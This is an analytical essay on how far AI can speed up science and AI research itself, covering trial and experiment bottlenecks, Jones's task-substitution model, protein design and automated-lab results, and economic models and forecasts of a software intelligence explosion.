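Suppose a phase III trial needs 3,000 patients and has to follow each for two years. If 100 hospitals can recruit them in a year, 400 hospitals could do it in three months, and the trial would take two and a quarter years instead of three. Adding more hospitals could shorten recruitment further, but the trial would still take at least two years.

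Laboratory experiments and clinical trials have similar limits. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a billion cells from a single edited cell takes 30 doublings, or about a month. A thousand laboratories could grow a thousand different edited cells in that month, but none would finish sooner. Mice live for two to three years, so a study of their lifespan takes about that long. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, followed patients for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly and a shorter trial might have missed the drug's effect.

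A more effective drug needs fewer patients. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about

16 / d²

people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, where d is the effect measured in standard deviations between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 people per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. But the trial also has to look for harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes two years to appear, they also have to wait two years.

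Medical researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for an outcome by measuring an early sign of it. In trials of HIV drugs, they measure the amount of virus in patients' blood after some months instead of waiting to see who dies. This can save years, but it is dangerous if the sign doesn't reliably predict the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the assumption that this would prevent deaths. A large trial later found that patients given either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo. Better thinking might suggest which signs to trust, but researchers still need trials like this one to check them.

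### Jones's bottleneck model

The economist Benjamin Jones (a different person from Charles Jones, of the idea production function) has built a general model of such limits. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything up. Progress is proportional to

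[average of r(j)^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is the amount of work done on task j, and θ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The more negative θ is, the more the result depends on the tasks that get the least work. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means a σ of 0.5.

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it does most good. If AI takes up a share s of the budget and then becomes m times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

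[1 − s(1 − m^(−b))]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

As m grows without limit, this approaches (1 − s)^(−1/b). Suppose AI does half of all tasks, at first for the same cost as people, and then becomes infinitely productive. If θ is −1, b is ½ and the speedup is (½)^(−2), or 4. Progress doubles because half the tasks no longer slow it down, and doubles again because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the other half. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −½), the speedup is 8.

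| What AI does | No substitution (σ = 0) | θ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | θ = −½ (σ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks, 50 times as productively | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Half the tasks, with unlimited productivity | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% of the tasks, with unlimited productivity | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Increasing the share of tasks AI does from half to 90% would speed up research far more than increasing its productivity on those tasks from 50 times a human's to infinity. With a θ of −1, Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the tasks people now do before a tenfold speedup was possible, however clever it was.

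His preferred value of −1 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated θ from differences between the people on each team, so applying it to machines is an assumption. He also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as dramatically. This is good evidence against a high σ in economics, though economists may have automated a task that mattered less than it seemed to.

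In the model, money is the scarce input, and money can be moved between tasks but calendar time can't. If the half that AI can't do is a two-year follow-up of patients, the laboratory can use its savings to run more trials, but no single trial will finish earlier. The fourfold gain is then a gain in research per dollar. If half of a single project's time is spent waiting, Amdahl's law still limits its speedup to a factor of 2.

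*How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), which also has Benjamin Jones as a lead author, estimates gains by field. If AI did every step that isn't physical, with the same budget, output would rise 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics. It would rise three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic* (2026). For a field where 40% of the work stays physical, the formula above gives 2.5 with no substitution and 6.25 with a θ of −1, so the estimate of three to four implies fairly strong bottlenecks. With full adoption of today's AI, the modelled gains are 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. These are all scenarios, and they don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

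### Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He was writing about future systems, which he thought might arrive as early as 2026. He expected a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because he thought experiments, data and human institutions would slow research.

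Amodei mainly argues that a few discoveries, particularly new tools for measuring or changing living things, drive much of the progress in biology. He thinks scientists could have made many of them years earlier. Researchers first noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Waiting for cells or patients did not cause most of that delay, so more and better thinking could have shortened it. Amodei also argues that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, which fits the 16/d² rule.

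In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress, at the old rate, across technology as a whole. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

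They give several reasons experiments would not hold this back. Simulations could replace some physical tests, such as in biochemistry and materials science, and AI could find new results in old data. Where experiments are unavoidable, researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best ones. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed first by people working under AI direction and later by robots.

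How well their allowance for experiments works depends on σ. Raising the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold makes sense if extra thought can always make up for missing experiments. But if θ is −1 and experiments make up half the tasks, even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would make progress only four times as fast. Their forecast therefore depends on laboratories multiplying as well, or on simulations taking over much of the laboratory work. They expect both, but neither follows from having more AI researchers, and robots and laboratories take time to build.

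Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Jones replies, in effect, that this enormous gain has not done much on its own to speed up drug design. Both points are right, and together they suggest that simulation can transform one step in a few years while leaving most of the 13.5 years in place.

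They also disagree about how to add up progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the average matters, so great advances in mathematics and computing could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. Jones thinks the slow areas hold back the rest. Even if nobody died of cancer, people would still die of heart disease or dementia, so much longer lives require progress on all of them. Averaging is a reasonable way to count inventions, but it would be a misleading way to forecast health.

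### People and organisations

Laboratories and trials also depend on people's agreement. Before a trial can start, an ethics committee has to approve it, hospitals have to sign contracts and doctors have to find willing patients. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, even though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

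Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to research in *Could AI slow science?* Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress has not sped up to match. They suggest that helping each scientist write more may be like adding lanes to a motorway when traffic is queuing at a tollbooth. If reviewers and readers can't keep up, extra papers could even make important new ideas harder to find.

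The covid vaccines are evidence that institutions cause much of the usual delay. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, governments paid for factories before the results came in, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. All of this was possible before 2020, but nobody had a strong enough reason to do it. In ordinary times the US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug in ten months and a priority one in six, so the length of a review also depends partly on how much priority the regulator gives the drug.

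This supports Kapoor and his colleagues on what sets the pace today. It also gives the optimists some hope, because institutions sped up greatly once people badly wanted them to. But infections were so common during the pandemic that a trial of 30,000 people produced enough cases for a clear result within four months, and few diseases would allow that. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug would still need its 18 months even if there were no paperwork.

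### What scientists report

The effects of faster thinking on science are already visible. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a forty-hour week, that would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

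Saving time with AI has moved some of the delay further along the research process. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that roughly 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

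These are the scientists' own estimates, and the software developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about theirs. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The growing backlog is harder to explain as wishful thinking, since nobody gains by exaggerating it. We would expect such a backlog if AI helps scientists generate ideas faster but not test them faster.

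Records of what scientists ask AI to do fit the survey. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of scientists' sessions with Claude, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) finds that reading and writing make up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, yet 98% of the scientists it surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

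### Designing proteins and testing them

Protein design has changed more than most laboratory work, because thinking used to be the slow part. The usual aim is a small protein that binds to a chosen target, an early step towards some drugs. This once took a specialist weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its individual designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

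OpenAI announced similar work in November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). At least one protein bound each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate. OpenAI used specialised models, not GPT-6.2, to fill in the proteins' sequences and choose which ones to test. GPT-6.2 did better at redesigning the binding parts of existing antibody-like proteins, where 70% of 182 new versions bound. The companies used different targets, so we can't tell from their success rates whose model is better.

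A higher success rate saves little time here, because laboratories can make and test dozens of designs together. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of success, a laboratory would need 26 designs to be 95% sure of at least one success. At 35% it would need seven, but testing 26 takes hardly longer. The main saving in time comes from doing the design work in hours instead of months. A protein that binds still needs much more work before it can become a medicine, and those later stages have not got shorter.

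### Automated laboratories

Robots can take over some of the remaining human work. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for better mixtures of chemicals that use light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the starting ones. The robot worked through the night, but each reaction took as long as it would have with a person running it.

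In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a much larger automated laboratory. The model looked for a cheaper way to make a protein using the contents of broken-up cells. It tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. An ordinary laboratory could not have run nearly as many tests in that time. But the model completed only a few rounds because it had to wait for the results of each one before planning the next. This kind of automation allows many more tests in each round, but it shortens a round only where people caused the delay.

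Automated laboratories can also produce mistakes quickly. A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 planned new materials in 17 days. Other chemists who re-examined the data argued that it had misidentified many of the products and had made no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the software that interpreted the results accepted them on too little evidence, so better judgement would have helped more than a faster robot.

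For now, robots can do only a small part of experimental science. James Zou, who develops AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

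### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the target and design the molecule, and Insilico had a candidate ready for animal testing in about 18 months, compared with four and a half years for the same stages in Lilly's breakdown. Human trials then took about three years to produce phase II results, which isn't much faster than usual. The phase II trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo, but these groups had only 18 and 17 people.

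In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase I succeeded (88%), compared with 54% at Lilly. Of the ten that had finished phase II, four succeeded (40%), compared with 34% at Lilly. With so few trials, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. This pattern makes sense because phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI can learn to predict from data on thousands of earlier molecules. Phase II tests whether the researchers were right about the disease, and there is much less data on that.

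By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any AI-designed drug. The closest was probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda reported that December that the drug had succeeded in phase III trials. We can learn little about current AI from this record, because the drugs now in late trials come from systems that are at least five years old. At the usual pace, a molecule designed by a 2026 model would reach patients in about 2035.

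### Which fields could each route speed up most?

The ranking below is a judgement based on this evidence. For each route, 1 marks the field whose work that route could shorten most. The ranking assumes that robots and laboratory space grow along with the number of copies.

| Field | Faster thought | More copies | Better choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protein design | 2 | 3 | 5 |
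| Chemistry and materials | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Drug development | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ageing | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Mathematics ranks first throughout because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Protein design gains a great deal from speed because designing proteins used to take longer than testing them, but one round of tests already covers enough designs for most targets. Chemists often have many thousands of mixtures to try, so they gain more from extra copies and robots.

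The order of the experimental fields is nearly reversed when they are ranked by how much they would gain from better choices, because avoiding a bad experiment saves more time when the experiment is long. Drug developers spend most of their time and money on projects that fail. Experiments on ageing take even longer, but better judgement is harder to acquire in that field. A blood test that reliably predicted how much a treatment would extend life could save researchers decades, but checking its reliability would require following some people until they died.

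## What do economic models predict when the routes are combined?

AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and better systems can do more of it. If a company halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, its chips can run twice as many, and they can all look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Economists and forecasters have built several models to work out which effect is stronger.

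Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an invented example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the three doublings instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, efficiency in theory becomes infinite after eight months. Forethought calls this second case, in which progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, a software intelligence explosion.

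I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns could prevent it. In the first version of the example, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

### When does progress keep accelerating?

The idea production function gives the general rule. The growth rate of software efficiency, A, is δ R^λ A^(−β), where R is research effort. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting δ absorb the constant, gives a growth rate of

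δ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. Each doubling of all the research done so far then more than doubles the efficiency of software.

Since β equals λ/r, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ(1 − 1/r))

If λ is 0.5 and r is 2, the factor is about 1.19, and each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, the factor is about 0.92, and each doubling takes 9% longer.

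Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, while λ affects how sharply it does so. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. If r is 2, efficiency would become infinite after a little over six months with λ at 0.5, and after about three and a half months with λ at 1. If r is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, progress would slow down, but software would still become about 360 times as efficient in the first year. Because progress would start so fast, it could be hard for some time to tell this slowdown from an explosion.

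The one-month figure is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suggests that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The size of this initial speed-up depends on λ and on how many researchers automation adds, but the speed-up happens whatever the value of r.

No explosion could continue forever, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed stock of chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall below 1 and eventually to 0. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

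### Copies, speed or a better model

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that the company uses every gain in efficiency to run more copies, but it could instead run faster copies or train a better model. The table shows how one doubling of software efficiency changes the growth rate in each case. It sets λ at 0.5 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The last two rows use Davidson's estimates that doubling effective training compute makes research 1.52 or 1.27 times as fast.

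| How the company uses the gain | Growth rate multiplied by, if r = 0.8 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many copies | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 1.4 times as many copies, each 1.4 times as fast | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| The same number of copies, each twice as fast | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| A better model, on Davidson's higher estimate | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| A better model, on Davidson's lower estimate | 0.82 | 1.07 |

The second row roughly matches what happens when engineers get the same ability from a model half the size, since by Erdil's rule of thumb such a model can run about 1.4 times as fast. In that case, progress accelerates even with r at 0.8. Some of the gain from better software comes as extra speed, which avoids the λ penalty, so the standard condition may be too strict.

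However, the rows with extra speed assume that experiments speed up as much as thinking does and that the copies aren't already running near the hardware's maximum speed.

One improvement may also help in more than one way. A better training method can produce a more capable model, and engineers can then make the same model cheaper or faster to run. Forethought thinks allowing for these stacked gains might raise r by up to a factor of two.

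### How high are the returns to research?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's roughest example covers algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. A similar calculation by Epoch AI gave 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning the best use of limited resources.

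Tadepalli lists these estimates for AI alongside his own:

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several areas combined | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
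| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates also aren't independent, since several use the same data on algorithmic progress.

The estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research effort. In Tadepalli's calculation, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the logarithms gives an r of 1.07. He notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. If the whole sector produced the same gains, r would be about 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as research effort, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r would be 0.80. The measured rate of progress is the same in all three cases, but r ranges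 from well above the threshold to below it.

The number of staff at leading companies seems the best of the three measures if most useful ideas come from inside those companies. But much of what the companies use, including the many later refinements to the transformer, came from a wider community that grew more slowly. Some people who joined the companies had already been doing similar research elsewhere, so counting only company staff can make total research effort appear to grow faster than it did.

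A further problem is that all these estimates come from years when the stock of chips was growing. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 if the stock is fixed. It argues that r could still exceed 1 because better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

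If experiments don't come to need less compute in this way, the condition is much harder to meet. With Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise total research effort only 1.46-fold, so an explosion would require r to be above 1.8. On Whitfill and Wu's second interpretation, in which companies need experiments of nearly full size and can't replace them with labour, extra researchers alone would not produce an explosion at any value of r.

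### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The simple model assumes that AI already does all research. Tadepalli asks whether an explosion could begin while people still do some of it. In his model, better efficiency increases the amount of AI labour, while better capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

The table gives research effort in his model as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, using his value of 0.61 for σ between tasks. AI labour is the number of human researchers whose work the chips could match on tasks AI can do.

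| AI labour compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

Adding AI labour does little in the first column because people still have to do half the tasks. Adding capability makes no difference between the last two columns of the first row, because ten researchers' worth of AI labour can't do more than ten researchers' work, however many tasks it covers. To raise research effort indefinitely, a company has to keep increasing both AI labour and capability.

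Both improvements also have to be fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let η be the percentage by which AI labour per chip rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, and let μ be the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. An explosion then requires

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is familiar from the simple model, where η was 1. The second is easier to meet when σ is higher, because other tasks can then make up for more of the work that AI can't do. Jones (2025) also models tasks that hold each other back, but Tadepalli adds feedback in which better AI can do a larger share of the tasks.

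Tadepalli compares the conditions with data by dividing both sides of each condition by β to get a return, which has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, as before. The capability return is 3.45, so the share of human-only tasks is shrinking more than three times as fast as the condition requires.

### How solid are the two numbers?

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the capability return from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its 50% horizon and none that is longer. He uses METR's data on how long tasks take people to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which don't count when the stock of chips is fixed.

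The 60% estimate is based on little data. It depends on how much of the total work lies in long tasks, but only 15 of the 96 tasks he uses took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If he includes all tasks longer than one hour in the fit, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still above the 1 needed for the capability condition to hold. It would also be about 1.4 if tasks could not substitute for each other at all. Under both of these pessimistic assumptions together, it would fall to about 0.5, and the condition would fail.

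The horizon may also be a poor guide to which research tasks AI can do. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and choosing a research direction has neither. If some short tasks require judgement that AI lacks, AI won't be able to do them even with a longer horizon.

The efficiency return is much closer to its threshold, and its data are no better. Tadepalli combines four estimates of the yearly growth in efficiency. The first, which is closest to what he needs, uses the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance and gives about 3.2-fold a year. Two others use the computing power needed for training and give 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. The fourth gives only about 1.1-fold. The efficiency return would be about 1.4 using only the first estimate and about 0.1 using only the last.

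The low estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without later innovations. They attribute most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to methods whose benefits grow with the scale of training. If that is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips might soon exhaust these gains. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods for large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Without new chips, they might instead look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how quickly they would find them.

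### What 49% of simulations means

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with six inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of them. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, so the percentage partly depends on their widths and centres. The central estimate of 1.07 is close to the threshold of 1, so small changes in these choices can move many simulations across it. The data also describe past research by people, which may be a poor guide to research done mostly by AI. Every simulation uses the same equations, so the 49% doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

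The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%.

Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, which makes an explosion look more likely than it would be if experiments were a serious bottleneck. He also counts doing a task better as an efficiency gain, which makes an explosion look less likely because one driven by superhuman research taste can't occur in the model. AI also never takes over the last of the human tasks in the model.

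### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by a given amount. They measure model capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their calculation uses past data suggesting that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. It also assumes a return to research of 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For progress to keep accelerating, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% more for each point.

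They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, the productivity gain from AI at Anthropic rose from about nothing to the fourfold gain its staff reported, which is about 9% a point if spread evenly. At that rate, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, too little to sustain an acceleration.

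The true figure was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain would give about 6% per point. Total research effort also rises more slowly than productivity per employee. On this evidence, the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself over the period as a whole.

But this average is consistent with a rapidly rising return. If productivity had risen 1.5-fold over the first eight points and then reached four times its starting level over the next eight, the return would have been about 5% a point at first and 12% later. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

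TasteVal scores have recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, which is almost exactly the rate that the threshold requires, so research taste may be improving faster than the overall figure. But choosing experiments well is only one part of research effort.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-part system in which AI can improve only one part. If each part uses half the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down unless AI learned to improve the other part. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed.

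METR found signs of such a limit when it gave AI agents larger budgets to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1% speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The result comes from one heavily optimised program, but it suggests that spending more on copies of a given model could stop helping well before a simple power law predicts.

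Progress could also accelerate in some abilities and not in others. Optimising code gives quick and clear feedback, so AI might become much better at it without improving as much at work whose quality is hard to check. The loop could still sustain itself if the abilities that improve are the ones AI research needs. The wider economy would then gain less than the pace of progress on benchmarks suggests.

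### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

The models so far hold the stock of chips fixed, which isolates the effect of better software. But a company with much better AI could also design better chips, earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models these connections as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026).

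Feedback between sectors can produce an explosion even if no sector would explode alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software progress 0.8% faster and chip progress 0.3% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes chip progress 0.8% faster and software progress 0.3% faster. If only software improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because its pace would rise by less than its level. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase. The general condition for an explosion, for any number of sectors, is that the combined feedback must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

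In a second feedback loop, better AI raises economic output, and the extra income pays for more research. Something similar already happens within AI companies, whose revenue grows as their models improve, though outside investors still fund much of their spending.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In economic models, a singularity is a point at which growth becomes infinite. In reality, growth would become so fast that some limit outside the model would constrain it. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change the result as long as automation spreads quickly enough, a requirement similar to Tadepalli's capability condition.

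The six years can't be compared directly with an explosion that takes months, because the faster case assumes that software alone is enough. The network can produce an explosion even if software alone isn't enough, because chips and the economy provide the missing feedback. This kind of acceleration would probably be more gradual at first, since building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing a program.

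### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is the most detailed attempt to date these events. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and people are no longer needed for AI research. In the third, AI keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

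In this model, coding matters less as it gets faster, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Later progress depends mostly on taste. In the fastest simulations, each improvement in taste makes the next one come sooner, even without better coding or more chips. Other simulations slow down, and further progress then requires more compute.

The forecasters' first stage ends with the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project says its next update, in August 2026, shortened its timelines slightly further.

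A simple version of the August method derives such a date from three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI already doubles the speed of coding, the amount by which this speedup multiple exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. That excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the excess doubled every eight months instead, the date would be mid-2029.

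Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. His version of the model gives 70%, which he lowers to allow for things the model leaves out. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no slowdown by governments or by agreement.

The forecasters also disagree about how soon superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work, would follow the Automated Coder. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The August update made very fast transitions less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better methods. Halstead also assumes, in a quarter of his simulations, that steps nobody has thought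 of yet make the transition take at least six months.

### How the models compare

| Model | Speed | Copies | Quality | Can experiments hold progress back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Part of total research effort | Rise with software efficiency | Converted into an equivalent gain in efficiency | Only through a lower estimate of r | r of about 0.5–2 with chips fixed |
| Tadepalli | Part of efficiency | Rise with efficiency | New tasks are separate; better work on a task counts as efficiency | No | Returns of 1.07 and 3.45; explosion in 49% of simulations |
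| Cunningham and colleagues | No separate role | Depend on inference compute | Score on a general index | Yes | About 9% per point, below the threshold of 15% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Part of total research effort | Part of total research effort | Share of tasks AI can do | Bottlenecks can slow the loop | Singularity within six years in one simulation |
| AI Futures | Faster coding | More coding labour | Separate multiplier for research taste | Yes | From an explosion in months to a slowdown |

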